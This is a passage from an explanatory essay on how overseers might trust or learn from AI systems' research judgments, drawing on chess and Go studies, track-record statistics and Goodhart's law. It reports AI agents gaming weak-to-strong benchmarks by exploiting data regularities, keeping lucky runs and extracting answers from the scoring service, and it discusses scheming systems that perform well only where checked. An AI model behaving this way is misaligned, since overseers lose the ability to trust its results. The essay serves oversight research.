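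The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran the network on human games and on AlphaZero's games and extracted the main patterns in its activations for each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 initial directions would remain. A concept that passes is unusual in human play as this network represents it, but some grandmaster may still have known it.

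### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four leading chess grandmasters. Each player first solved puzzles built from positions with high concept scores. The players then studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for such puzzles, and finally solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

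| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | about 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four improved, but each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles, and the fourth player's gain was about one more correct answer. The study also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been slightly easier, or the players may have got better through practice alone. They may also have learned a general lesson, such as looking twice at odd moves, rather than the specific concepts. A control group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions could have tested the first two explanations, and another that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have tested the third.

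Scoring the players by agreement with AlphaZero is less of a problem in chess than it would be in other fields, because AlphaZero is much stronger than they are. But a player who chooses AlphaZero's move in a puzzle might not be able to handle the position that follows.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machines can guide discovery and teaching at the highest human level. The study suggests this is possible, but it is too small to show how much people can learn this way. Most of what the grandmasters gained was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Overseers who learned to recognize good research directions from examples might likewise choose better without being able to explain their choices to a funding committee.

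### Putting an engine's preferences into words

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) wanted explanations that players could read, so they asked language models why Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, prefers one move to another. The models had to answer with "motifs", features that a position either has or lacks, such as a bishop trapped behind its own pawns. Each motif was a short computer program, so the researchers could check for it automatically on any board.

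They tested whether a motif generalizes. For each of 100 positions from master games, Stockfish played out several continuations, which gave three groups of boards:

- positives, which follow the best move and keep its advantage;
- negatives, which follow a weaker move;
- nearby negatives, which follow the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake.

The language model saw four positives and four negatives, then proposed motifs that should be true of the positives and false of the negatives. The researchers tested each motif on eight new boards from each of the three groups and scored it by the lowest of its three accuracies.

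In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" failed to explain the advantage because the pawn was still on d6 in all eight nearby negatives, where the advantage had gone. A motif that gets all eight of those boards wrong scores zero, even if, like this one, it is true of the positives and false of the other negatives.

Language models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for motifs. Average scores ranged from 3.1% for Claude Fable 5 to 17.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One motif from Claude Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook.

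Press and Golubev then gave the same models a method called BinProp. A model proposes a motif, and software counts how often it is true in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The software keeps a motif if the gap between the two rates exceeds one percentage point and the motif does not largely duplicate a better one. The model sees the result and tries again, for 100 rounds. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks kept motifs that have a large gap and fit the boards in question.

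All eight models improved. Fable 5 rose from the lowest score to the highest, 29.6%, and the weakest model reached 17.4%. The same method also improved all eight models' scores on Go.

These percentages are useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on their own. A rule that classified every board at random would score about 35% on average, more than any of these systems, because its mistakes would be spread evenly over the three groups. Real motifs tend to classify similar boards the same way, so a motif that misclassifies one nearby negative often misclassifies all eight. In a separate test, sets of motifs with higher scores more often matched Stockfish's evaluation of which of two continuations was better, which is stronger evidence that the scores are meaningful.

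The results with human players were weaker. Fifteen titled players compared explanations in pairs and preferred BinProp's 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Some motifs were also hard to interpret. Of GPT-5.5's 44 motifs, 37 combined several ideas, so the same motif could be true for different reasons on different boards.

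Press and Golubev note that their metric does not test whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. A high-scoring motif is a justification that holds up on new cases, which is more than fluency alone shows, but it is not a faithful explanation. It is enough for a player who needs ideas that win games, whether or not Stockfish uses them, but an overseer trying to predict a system's next recommendation needs a faithful explanation.

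### Human concepts in the deeper layers

Concepts inside a network can mislead people too. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter chess network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes (simple classifiers) on its activations to detect six human concepts, including control of the center and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away).

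The best probes were about 80 to 85% accurate in the early layers, but their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network drifts towards "alien" representations as it gets closer to choosing a move.

A more mundane explanation is that the deeper layers, which have to produce a move, may discard information that is no longer needed or keep it in a form that simple probes can't detect. The probes also had few examples to learn from, and the most flexible kind did worst, which may be a sign of overfitting.

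The researchers also took a probe trained on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Its accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They interpret this as evidence that the network memorized familiar patterns and did not learn the general concept. The network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, which is at least consistent with that interpretation.

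Either way, finding a concept in a network is weak evidence that the concept determines the network's choices. Suppose the laboratory probed its research-judging system and found that the early layers clearly represented novelty and feasibility. The system's recommendations might still depend on something else computed in later layers.

### Asking the system to teach

AlphaZero cannot answer questions, so the grandmasters had to work everything out from its moves. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using language models' ability to converse to help people understand them. They define agentic interpretability as a multi-turn conversation in which the system takes the initiative, keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the person understand the system better.

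Their example builds on the grandmaster study. A version of AlphaZero based on a language model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could name a new concept "super_chess_37", set puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability, and answer the player's questions. For research, they imagine a model trained on a project's whole history, including the failures and the developers' discussions, that could point out patterns the team had missed.

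This is a proposal, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge its difficulties. Experiments are hard to control or repeat because every conversation goes differently and the person's answers are part of the method. Lessons about things no human knows are hard to check. The approach also depends on the system's cooperation, and they say that inspecting the network directly may suit safety-critical uses better.

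Even a cooperative AI tutor could teach people the wrong thing, because a system's explanations of its choices often don't match how it made them. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, which could partly address this problem. If a system's stated reason for favoring a proposal is the proposal's low cost, researchers could suppress the activations that represent cost and check whether the system still favors it.

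### What Go players have learned

Strong programs became available to Go players in 2017, creating a much larger, uncontrolled version of the grandmaster study. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of players' individual moves had been fairly stable until then. It improved by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at about two points above its earlier level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

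Korean players in the army provided something like the control group that the grandmaster study lacked. They had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service could also have reduced their practice, but the comparison still makes it harder to attribute the general improvement to chance or better coaching.

Part of the improvement could be memorization. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight moves of nearly 70,000 professional games and found that players changed their opening patterns significantly after 2017. Its subtitle describes the effect as "advancing knowledge while reducing diversity". *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched AI moves much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying AI. Shin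 Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chooses the same move as AI over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

Players probably do more than copy the programs. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that players made more novel moves after superhuman AI arrived, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. This is compatible with the loss of diversity, since players may abandon old patterns and still end up playing like each other. Players also face positions that no program has shown them, where memorized openings are of limited help.

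Top Go players have not yet deduced the general principles behind AI moves, according to Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University. One leading player says that learning from AI depends less on reasoning through each move than on developing a "gut feeling". Both comments come from Michelle Kim's report for MIT Technology Review, which is quoted in Matovic's forum thread *Article - AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026).

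Human players also remain far behind the programs. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat the program KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible.

Ten years of study by highly motivated experts produced better players but few stated principles. Researchers who spent years working alongside a system with superhuman research taste might likewise make better choices but still get recommendations they could not explain.

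### Whether the method would transfer to research

The most important difference between chess and science is that correct answers are easier to check in chess, which is partly why Schut and colleagues chose it. An engine can evaluate a chess position in moments, and anyone who doubts the evaluation can play the position out. Finding out whether a research direction works may take years and a large part of a laboratory's compute. Without those results, a study can only score people on their agreement with the system, and a research system is much less reliable than AlphaZero. For example, someone who learned to copy Wen and colleagues' predictor perfectly would also copy its frequent mistakes.

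Games also supply almost unlimited data, which helps a method whose first filter discards more than 97% of candidates. BinProp uses 200,000 positions, each with an engine's evaluation, and could easily have used more. The predictors trained on experimental results had only thousands of pairs. Tong and colleagues' citation data come closer in size, but concepts extracted from a citation judge might only describe what makes papers popular.

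Chess positions are comparable because the goal never changes, so a trapped bishop is as bad now as it was in 1900. In research, a feature can stop predicting success because people learned about it, as when every group has already tried a promising kind of data. A concept may also apply only to one type of goal or, as Mule and colleagues' results suggest, to one field. The laboratory's 100 directions have different goals, so the system may not have a single concept of a good direction that people could learn.

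Schut and colleagues used search trees to get pairs of continuations that began from the same position and differed in one choice. A predictor that reads two research proposals and predicts which will do better has no such tree, and a replacement is hard to find. The nearest equivalent is the log of an AI researcher that tried several continuations of the same project, as the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did. Press and Golubev suggest that BinProp could explain why one long run by an AI agent succeeds while a similar one fails. But the branches would have to be short and use little compute, so they would mostly teach people about experiments rather than research directions.

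The last condition is that the learners already share enough concepts with the teacher. The grandmasters had decades of practice and shared many concepts with AlphaZero, so a few examples could be enough to suggest what was new. Specialists reading about their own problem may be in a similar position, but a committee that covers several fields is not. Researchers also disagree much more about which proposals are good than strong chess players do about which moves are good, so they may not have a common starting point for learning.

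A laboratory could best meet these conditions for small, repeated choices within one field, such as judging which of two training methods will score higher on a benchmark. For choices between whole research directions, it would have too few results, too little data and no common goal.

### An experiment on a research-judging model

A fair test would start under the most favorable conditions. The researchers would need a model whose activations they can record, so only OpenAI could use GPT-4.1. Others could use an open model with about 8 billion parameters, trained on benchmark results as Mule and colleagues' model was. The researchers would collect pairs of methods that the model judges correctly and most human specialists judge incorrectly, because those are the pairs people could learn from.

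They could then look for a sparse direction that separates the winning methods from the losing ones, as Schut and colleagues did for lines of play. A model of this size typically has about 4,000 activations per word in each layer, so with only 200 pairs, some direction will almost always separate winners from losers, even if the researchers shuffle the labels. They would have to test each direction on pairs they had not used to find it, and compare it with directions found from shuffled labels.

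A direction that survives could still represent something trivial, so the researchers would check whether it merely tracks a description's length or mathematical complexity, as Wen and colleagues did when they looked for shortcuts. To test whether the model uses the direction, they could raise or lower the activations along it and see whether the model's choices change. They could also borrow Press and Golubev's nearby negative, editing a winning proposal so that it keeps its vocabulary but loses the feature that supposedly made it good.

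The next step would be to teach the extracted concepts to specialists, say 40 of them, with the control group that the chess study lacked. Half would study pairs that illustrate the concepts, and the other half would spend the same time on randomly chosen pairs from the same field, also with their results. Everyone would then judge 50 new pairs whose outcomes neither they nor the model had seen. At nine minutes per judgment, the time Wen and colleagues' specialists took, the judging would take seven and a half hours per person and 300 hours in total. A test of this size could probably detect a difference in accuracy of ten percentage points between the groups, but not one of three.

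Getting the answers would take more work than anything else. Fifty new pairs contain 100 methods, and the researchers in the execution study needed an average of 103 hours to carry out an idea. At that rate, testing all 100 methods would take 10,300 hours. AI agents could now do much of this work, but someone would have to check that they implemented both methods in each pair equally well.

The laboratory should score the specialists' predictions against both the experimental results and the model's predictions. If the group that studied the concepts predicted the results better than the control group did, it would have learned something true about research. If its predictions were only closer to the model's, it might have learned the model's quirks.

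Some of the concepts might be ones that nobody should learn, such as a preference for proposals that name a certain benchmark. Finding such a concept would still be useful, because overseers could discount the recommendations that depended on it.

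## Trusting unexplained choices on past results

Overseers who can neither follow a system's reasons nor learn its concepts can still count how often its past choices turned out to be right, and use that track record as evidence about its next ones. People already trust many things they can't follow because of their track records. Few patients could check a surgeon's reasoning, and few biologists could explain every part of the sequencing machine whose output they publish. By the same argument, the laboratory could fund the four directions that its overseers don't understand if the system's earlier unexplained choices had turned out well.

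A track record justifies trusting unexplained choices only if it is long enough to rule out luck and the next choices resemble the ones in the record. Both conditions are harder to meet for research directions than for surgery.

### Experts, simulations and aspirin

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, appraisals by third parties, signs of bias, and track records. He thought track records might be the best evidence. But someone who can't judge an expert's present answer could not have judged the earlier ones either. Goldman replied that many answers become checkable later. For example, only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able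 to see whether it happens.

He also pointed out that some successes are too specific to be lucky guesses. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among countless ones that didn't. Picking the better of two proposals is much less impressive, since a coin flip would be right half the time. Overseers can therefore learn more from each result by asking for more specific predictions. A system guessing at random would have only one chance in 10,000 of naming the best of 100 directions two years running.

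Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, made a similar argument about computer simulations, which can involve more steps than any person could check. Under their view, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from Goldman, in which a good cup of coffee from a reliable espresso machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

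They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree;
- the history of successes and failures with similar techniques;
- expert knowledge.

They also think researchers need reasons to trust each source. Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general, and offers it as an alternative to demanding transparency.

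A network that chooses research directions has less of this support than a simulation does. It doesn't implement a theory, so there are no equations to verify it against. Expert knowledge helps little with choices that experts can't justify. The laboratory could check for robustness by training a second system, but if both learned from the same archive, they might agree because they share its flaws. Trust in the network then depends mostly on its past results.

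The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should be willing to accept AI systems based on past results without an explanation, as they have long done with treatments. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out his case before criticizing it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium stabilizes mood. If hospitals choose a less accurate system because people can understand it, some patients will get worse care. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless another benefit to patients makes up for the errors.

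A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they had a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with medicines is a strong argument against banning opaque systems, but they deny that it shows accuracy should always come first. A diagnosis helps a patient only through what doctors do with it, and doctors may ignore or misread a system they don't understand. A less accurate system that they can interpret may therefore leave patients healthier.

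The same could happen in research, because choosing a direction is only the start of the work. A team that knows why a direction should succeed can tell whether a bad early result threatens the idea or only the team's implementation of it. The team may give up too early or carry on too long if it knows only that the system is usually right. It could ask the system again at every setback, but it would then need to know the system's track record on that kind of advice too.

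Another weakness in London's comparison with drugs is that the laboratory tries each research direction only once and usually doesn't learn what would have happened without it. A drug trial, by contrast, gives the same drug to hundreds of similar patients and compares them with others who did not get it.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. Reading a string theory textbook and trying to follow the physics is an output-focused way to judge its accuracy. Process-focused evaluation uses evidence about the process that produced the work, such as a track record. For the textbook, this could mean asking about its authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it.

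Most real judgments mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same details would be weak evidence. Similarly, a well-argued research proposal from an AI should persuade its overseers less if the AI could easily have argued as well for a bad direction.

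Carlsmith describes process-focused evaluation as a problem of generalization. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. The laboratory could similarly train a system on choices whose results are known within a day, test it on choices whose results take a month, and use its performance to decide how far to trust it on choices whose results take years.

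This would fail with a scheming system, one that deliberately misleads its overseers to gain power. Such a system could do good work wherever people could check it and bad work elsewhere. An honest system could also disappoint at level 3, because harder problems may need abilities that the easier ones never tested.

How quickly a record builds up depends on the field. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work: improving a number, such as a model's prediction error; ordinary science, where people have to interpret experiments; and conceptual work, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. A system could build a long record of improving a number within weeks. In conceptual work, later events may never settle who was right, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker history of reaching agreement. Some of the laboratory's 100 directions are probably conceptual,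 and waiting would not add them to the record.

### How many results a record needs

Suppose a system picks the better of two methods 60% of the time, and its overseers want to show that it isn't guessing. They might accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference from chance when there is none (a two-sided test) and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of pairs they need is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

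where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. All 194 pairs need results.

To compare the success rates of two groups of directions, say 30% for those the system chose and 20% for those that people chose, they would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

directions in each group. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference.

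| What the record should show | Results needed |
|---|---|
| 77% of pairs right, compared with 50% by chance | about 25 pairs |
| 60% of pairs right, compared with 50% | 194 pairs |
| 55% of pairs right, compared with 50% | about 780 pairs |
| 50% of directions succeed, compared with 20% | about 36 directions in each group |
| 30% of directions succeed, compared with 20% | about 290 directions in each group |
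| 4% of directions are breakthroughs, compared with 2% | about 1,140 directions in each group |

The 1,585 test pairs give strong evidence that the predictor trained on benchmark results does better than chance on pairs of that kind. The evidence is much weaker for the 45 harder pairs. The predictor got 29 of them right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

Research directions are different because they take so long. The laboratory can fund ten a year. If each takes a year and the system chooses five while people choose the other five, the laboratory will need 58 years to collect 290 in each group. Even if the system raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, the laboratory would need just over seven years to show it, and by then the developer would have replaced the system several times. Twenty laboratories that pooled their results could detect the smaller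 difference in about three years if they used the same system and agreed on what counts as a success.

Success rates can also mislead when a few directions produce most of the value. Suppose two systems each pursue 100 directions. The first has 30 successes worth one unit each. The second has 20 successes, of which 18 are worth one unit each and two are breakthroughs worth 50 each. The second system produces almost four times as much value (118 units compared with 30), but overseers who chose by success rate would pick the first.

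They can't easily count breakthroughs instead, because breakthroughs are rare. If 4% of one system's directions lead to a breakthrough, 50 of its directions still have a 13% chance of producing none. A system with half that rate has a 64% chance of producing at least one from the same number. A laboratory that judged the two systems on 50 directions each could quite easily keep the worse one. Human scientists' track records pose the same problem, so a researcher famous for one great success may owe that reputation partly to luck.

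These calculations assume that each result is independent of the others. Directions that rely on the same assumption tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less information than their number suggests. A standard correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of directions that share each assumption and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 200 directions fall into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only 200 / 3.7, or about 54, independent ones.

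The correction can't help if every choice in the record depends on the same assumption. For example, a system that always favored larger models would have an excellent record as long as larger models kept improving, but its overseers couldn't use that record to predict when the improvement would stop.

Asking other AI systems for a second opinion may not solve this. Goldman warns that agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reach their views independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Similarly, agreement among five copies of one model, or five models trained on the same archive, may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

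### Testing a system on discoveries that people have already made

The laboratory might avoid the long wait by testing its system on questions whose answers are already known. The forum post *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) suggests leaving everything written after 2020 out of the training data. Developers would then check whether the agents make better forecasts than people and discover the key results found in major fields since then. For alignment research, the post proposes withholding work from 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it the agents can rediscover.

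The proposal is meant to test whether AI agents can do research that nobody yet knows how to evaluate. People have the answers to the withheld questions but the system doesn't, so for the system the task resembles original research.

A laboratory could adapt the idea to choosing research directions. It could collect descriptions of 600 directions that research groups had started by 2020, ask the system to choose the best 300, and look up what became of all 600. The laboratory would then have enough results to detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 20%, without waiting for anyone to do the research. Developers already run simpler tests of this kind. For example, Artiles and colleagues used older papers to predict which combinations of ideas would appear in 2025.

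Withholding the later knowledge would be difficult. People revise web pages without updating the dates, and one overlooked review article could reveal dozens of outcomes. A model trained only on text from before 2020 would also differ from the one the laboratory uses, and would probably be weaker. One commenter on the post objected that the agents must be unable to tell original research from work that people can already grade. Hiding the difference would require severely limiting what they know, which might make them useless for many kinds of research.

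Past results also exist only for directions that people tried. If the system picks one that nobody pursued, there is no result to look up. Overseers would therefore have a long record for familiar choices but almost none for strange ones, where they most need help.

### What happened to the weak-to-strong agents' scores

The Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision had an excellent record on their developers' measure, recovering almost all of the performance gap. Wen and colleagues then examined how the agents had achieved their scores and whether their ideas worked elsewhere.

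The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks difficult to game. They removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and balanced some of the data so that obvious patterns would not reveal the answers. The agents still raised their scores by exploiting accidental regularities in the data, keeping the luckiest of many training runs, and using the scoring service to learn some of the answers. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

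On two of the three tasks, mathematics and coding, the agents could score well without using either the weak teacher's labels or the strong student's abilities. High scores reached this way were not evidence about weak-to-strong supervision, the problem they were supposed to measure. The usual safeguard, testing on data that differs from the training data, did not reveal this because the same regularities appeared in the test data. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main experiment on the third task, judging chatbot answers, which was harder to exploit. They used the other two to test whether ideas from the main experiment would carry over.

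The ideas carried over unevenly. The highest-scoring idea worked on both mathematics and coding. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

The researchers also tried one of the leading ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong and uses the strong model's own judgments to correct them. It had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiment. In production, the best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

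Wen and colleagues suspect they were partly at fault, because they had tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's judgments, and those judgments were too weak to correct the labels. A single attempt also can't show how often the agents' ideas fail at larger scale. But overseers who had committed a large budget to the method because of its score would have seen no clear improvement.

An exploit makes past results look better than they were, so a stricter scorer can correct the record. But the method that gained only 0.5 points in production may have worked exactly as reported in the small experiment. Better scoring of that experiment would not have predicted the production result, and the researchers could find out only by trying the method in production.

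### When a record is good enough

Overseers can reasonably rely on an AI's record when its next choice is the same kind of problem as its earlier ones. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a history of success in one domain may be unreliable in another. Mule and colleagues' small predictor, for example, was unreliable outside its field. The laboratory should therefore keep separate records for choosing the next experiment, comparing methods and choosing directions. A good record at choosing experiments and comparing methods would be weak evidence that the AI chooses directions well.

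The past results should also come from the same system that is making the new choice. Goldman thinks people trained by proven experts probably have similar expertise. Similarly, a new version of a model may deserve some trust based on its predecessor's results. But further training can change what a model tends to choose, so the laboratory should test the new version again wherever results come quickly.

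Someone independent has to do the scoring. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company that sells an AI researcher has a similar interest in its success. Judging by the weak-to-strong experiment, the system must also be unable to influence the score or practice on the test. Wen and colleagues recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets.

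The record must include every choice, because a selective one may reflect only luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 systems that all guess at random, on 50 pairs each, and reports only the best result. There is an 88% chance that at least one system will get 60% or more right. Complete records should be easier to keep for AI agents than for human scientists, who usually publish only what worked. The weak-to-strong agents' logs included every failed attempt by default. The laboratory would still know little about the directions its system rejected unless it funded a few of them, preferably chosen at random.

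A good record justifies relying on a system only if the laboratory can survive the system's mistakes. Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, warns that developers who wrongly judge a powerful AI system safe might not get another chance. A long run of successes is weak evidence against rare disasters. If none of 100 choices ended in disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At ten choices a year, that rate would mean a 26% chance of at least one disaster within a year. For choices that could end in disaster, overseers need some other reason for confidence, such as a justification they can check or a way to limit the damage.

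A record also covers only what the scorer measured. The system could choose 1,000 directions, and an independent body could count all of them and find that they raised benchmark scores far more often than any human expert's choices. If nobody had measured honesty, the overseers would still not know whether those directions had made the laboratory's models less honest.

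## Values that the reward leaves out

A laboratory that wants honest models can fail to reward honesty in three ways. It may not measure honesty. It may measure it poorly, for example with a test that catches clumsy lies but misses careful ones. Or it may measure it well but give it so little weight that a small gain in capability makes up for a large loss of honesty. Each failure needs a different fix, and the laboratory cannot tell from high scores on the outcome reward which of them, if any, has occurred.

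### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal:

- Regressional: the proxy is imperfect, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. Some of a laboratory's best pilot studies had a good idea, and others had a good random seed.
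- Extremal: optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy and the goal went together. Longer reasoning may improve a model's answers up to a point and then only fill pages.
- Causal: the overseer's own intervention breaks the link. Successful projects may tend to keep detailed logs, but a laboratory that rewards detailed logs will mostly get longer logs.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals breaks the link. Research groups that learn how an AI system ranks proposals can write their proposals to suit it.

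*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives drafting basketball players by height alone as an example of a regressional failure. This kind looks easiest to correct, because people who know how noisy a score is can discount it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, since behavior can change sharply as a system gets better at optimizing.

The damage also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. If a few of the laboratory's pilot studies have enormous errors, for example because test answers leaked into the training data, those studies will fill the top of the ranking.

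### Choosing ten directions by capability

Suppose the laboratory scores its 100 directions on expected capability gain and funds the top ten. Each direction also has a safety value, which nobody measures. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the average capability score of the top tenth, in standard deviations above the mean, is

φ(1.28) / 0.10 = 0.1755 / 0.10 ≈ 1.75

where 1.28 is the cutoff for the top tenth and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. (For exactly 100 directions the figure is about 1.73.) The expected safety value of the ten depends on ρ, the correlation between capability and safety:

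expected safety = ρ × 1.75

If the two are uncorrelated, the ten directions' expected safety is average. If the correlation is −0.3, perhaps because some of the fastest gains come from letting models reason in ways people can't read, their expected safety is about 0.53 standard deviations below average, even if nobody intends or notices this.

A correlation of +0.3 puts safety 0.53 above average. This could happen if many directions make models follow instructions better, which improves both safety and the reward. The laboratory gains some safety without choosing for it, but far less than the 1.75 it would gain if it did. The correlation may also differ between kinds of safety, so a laboratory that has found it for jailbreaks should not assume it for honesty.

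A system that can generate its own proposals can select more strongly because it has more to choose from. The best ten of 10,000 average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in capability, and with a correlation of −0.3, their safety averages about 1.0 standard deviation below the mean. The harm grows slowly here because the model uses the same correlation for extreme proposals as for ordinary ones. In extremal Goodhart, the correlation is different among extreme proposals.

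### When effort follows the reward

People and AI systems also decide how to divide their effort within a direction. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed that choice in their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A simplified version of their model has a researcher who puts effort x into improving benchmark scores and effort y into checking for hidden problems. The employer can measure only x and pays p for each unit of it. The researcher also finds both tasks worthwhile, at 3 per unit, but effort is tiring, and work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. The researcher chooses x and y to maximize

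px + 3(x + y) − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

At the maximum, a little more of either task adds nothing, so both derivatives are zero:

p + 3 − x − ½y = 0 and 3 − y − ½x = 0

The second equation gives y = 3 − ½x, so each extra unit of benchmark work removes half a unit of checking. Solving the two together gives

x = 2 + 4p/3 and y = 2 − 2p/3

Without a bonus, the researcher does two units of benchmark work and two of checking. With a bonus of 1.5, the researcher does four units of benchmark work and one of checking, and with a bonus of 3, six units of benchmark work and no checking. If the employer values a unit of checking three times as much as a unit of benchmark work, the value of the work falls from 8 to 7 to 6 as the bonus rises, before counting the cost of the bonus. The value would stay the same if a unit of checking were worth exactly twice as much as a unit of benchmark work.

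The result holds only if work on one task makes the other harder. If checking made benchmark work easier, the last term would have the opposite sign and a bonus would increase both. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the tasks do interfere and the unmeasured one matters enough, an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even with a good measure of the other task. Another option is to give the two tasks to different people.

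*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward function to writing a contract, because both require turning a goal into terms that can guide behavior. An AI system that does research doesn't get tired, but compute it spends on one task is not available for another. It may also start with useful habits from human writing, such as checking a method for side effects. If a human researcher is offered a bonus for other work, they may do less checking, but they are still interested in it. Outcome training, however, changes the AI system's weights, so it may remove the habit itself.

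### Driving an omitted attribute down

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* what happens if the optimization continues. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system's reward increases with some attributes and omits the rest.

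Their first theorem shows that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the reward, so the optimization could not yet have converged.

The harm from leaving an attribute out of the reward depends on how low that attribute can go. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses an example with two attributes. It fits the laboratory well if the attributes are capability, c, and safety, s. Total value is c + s, the resource limit is 2ᶜ + 2ˢ ≤ 20, and the system's reward is c alone.

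| Situation | Capability | Safety | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
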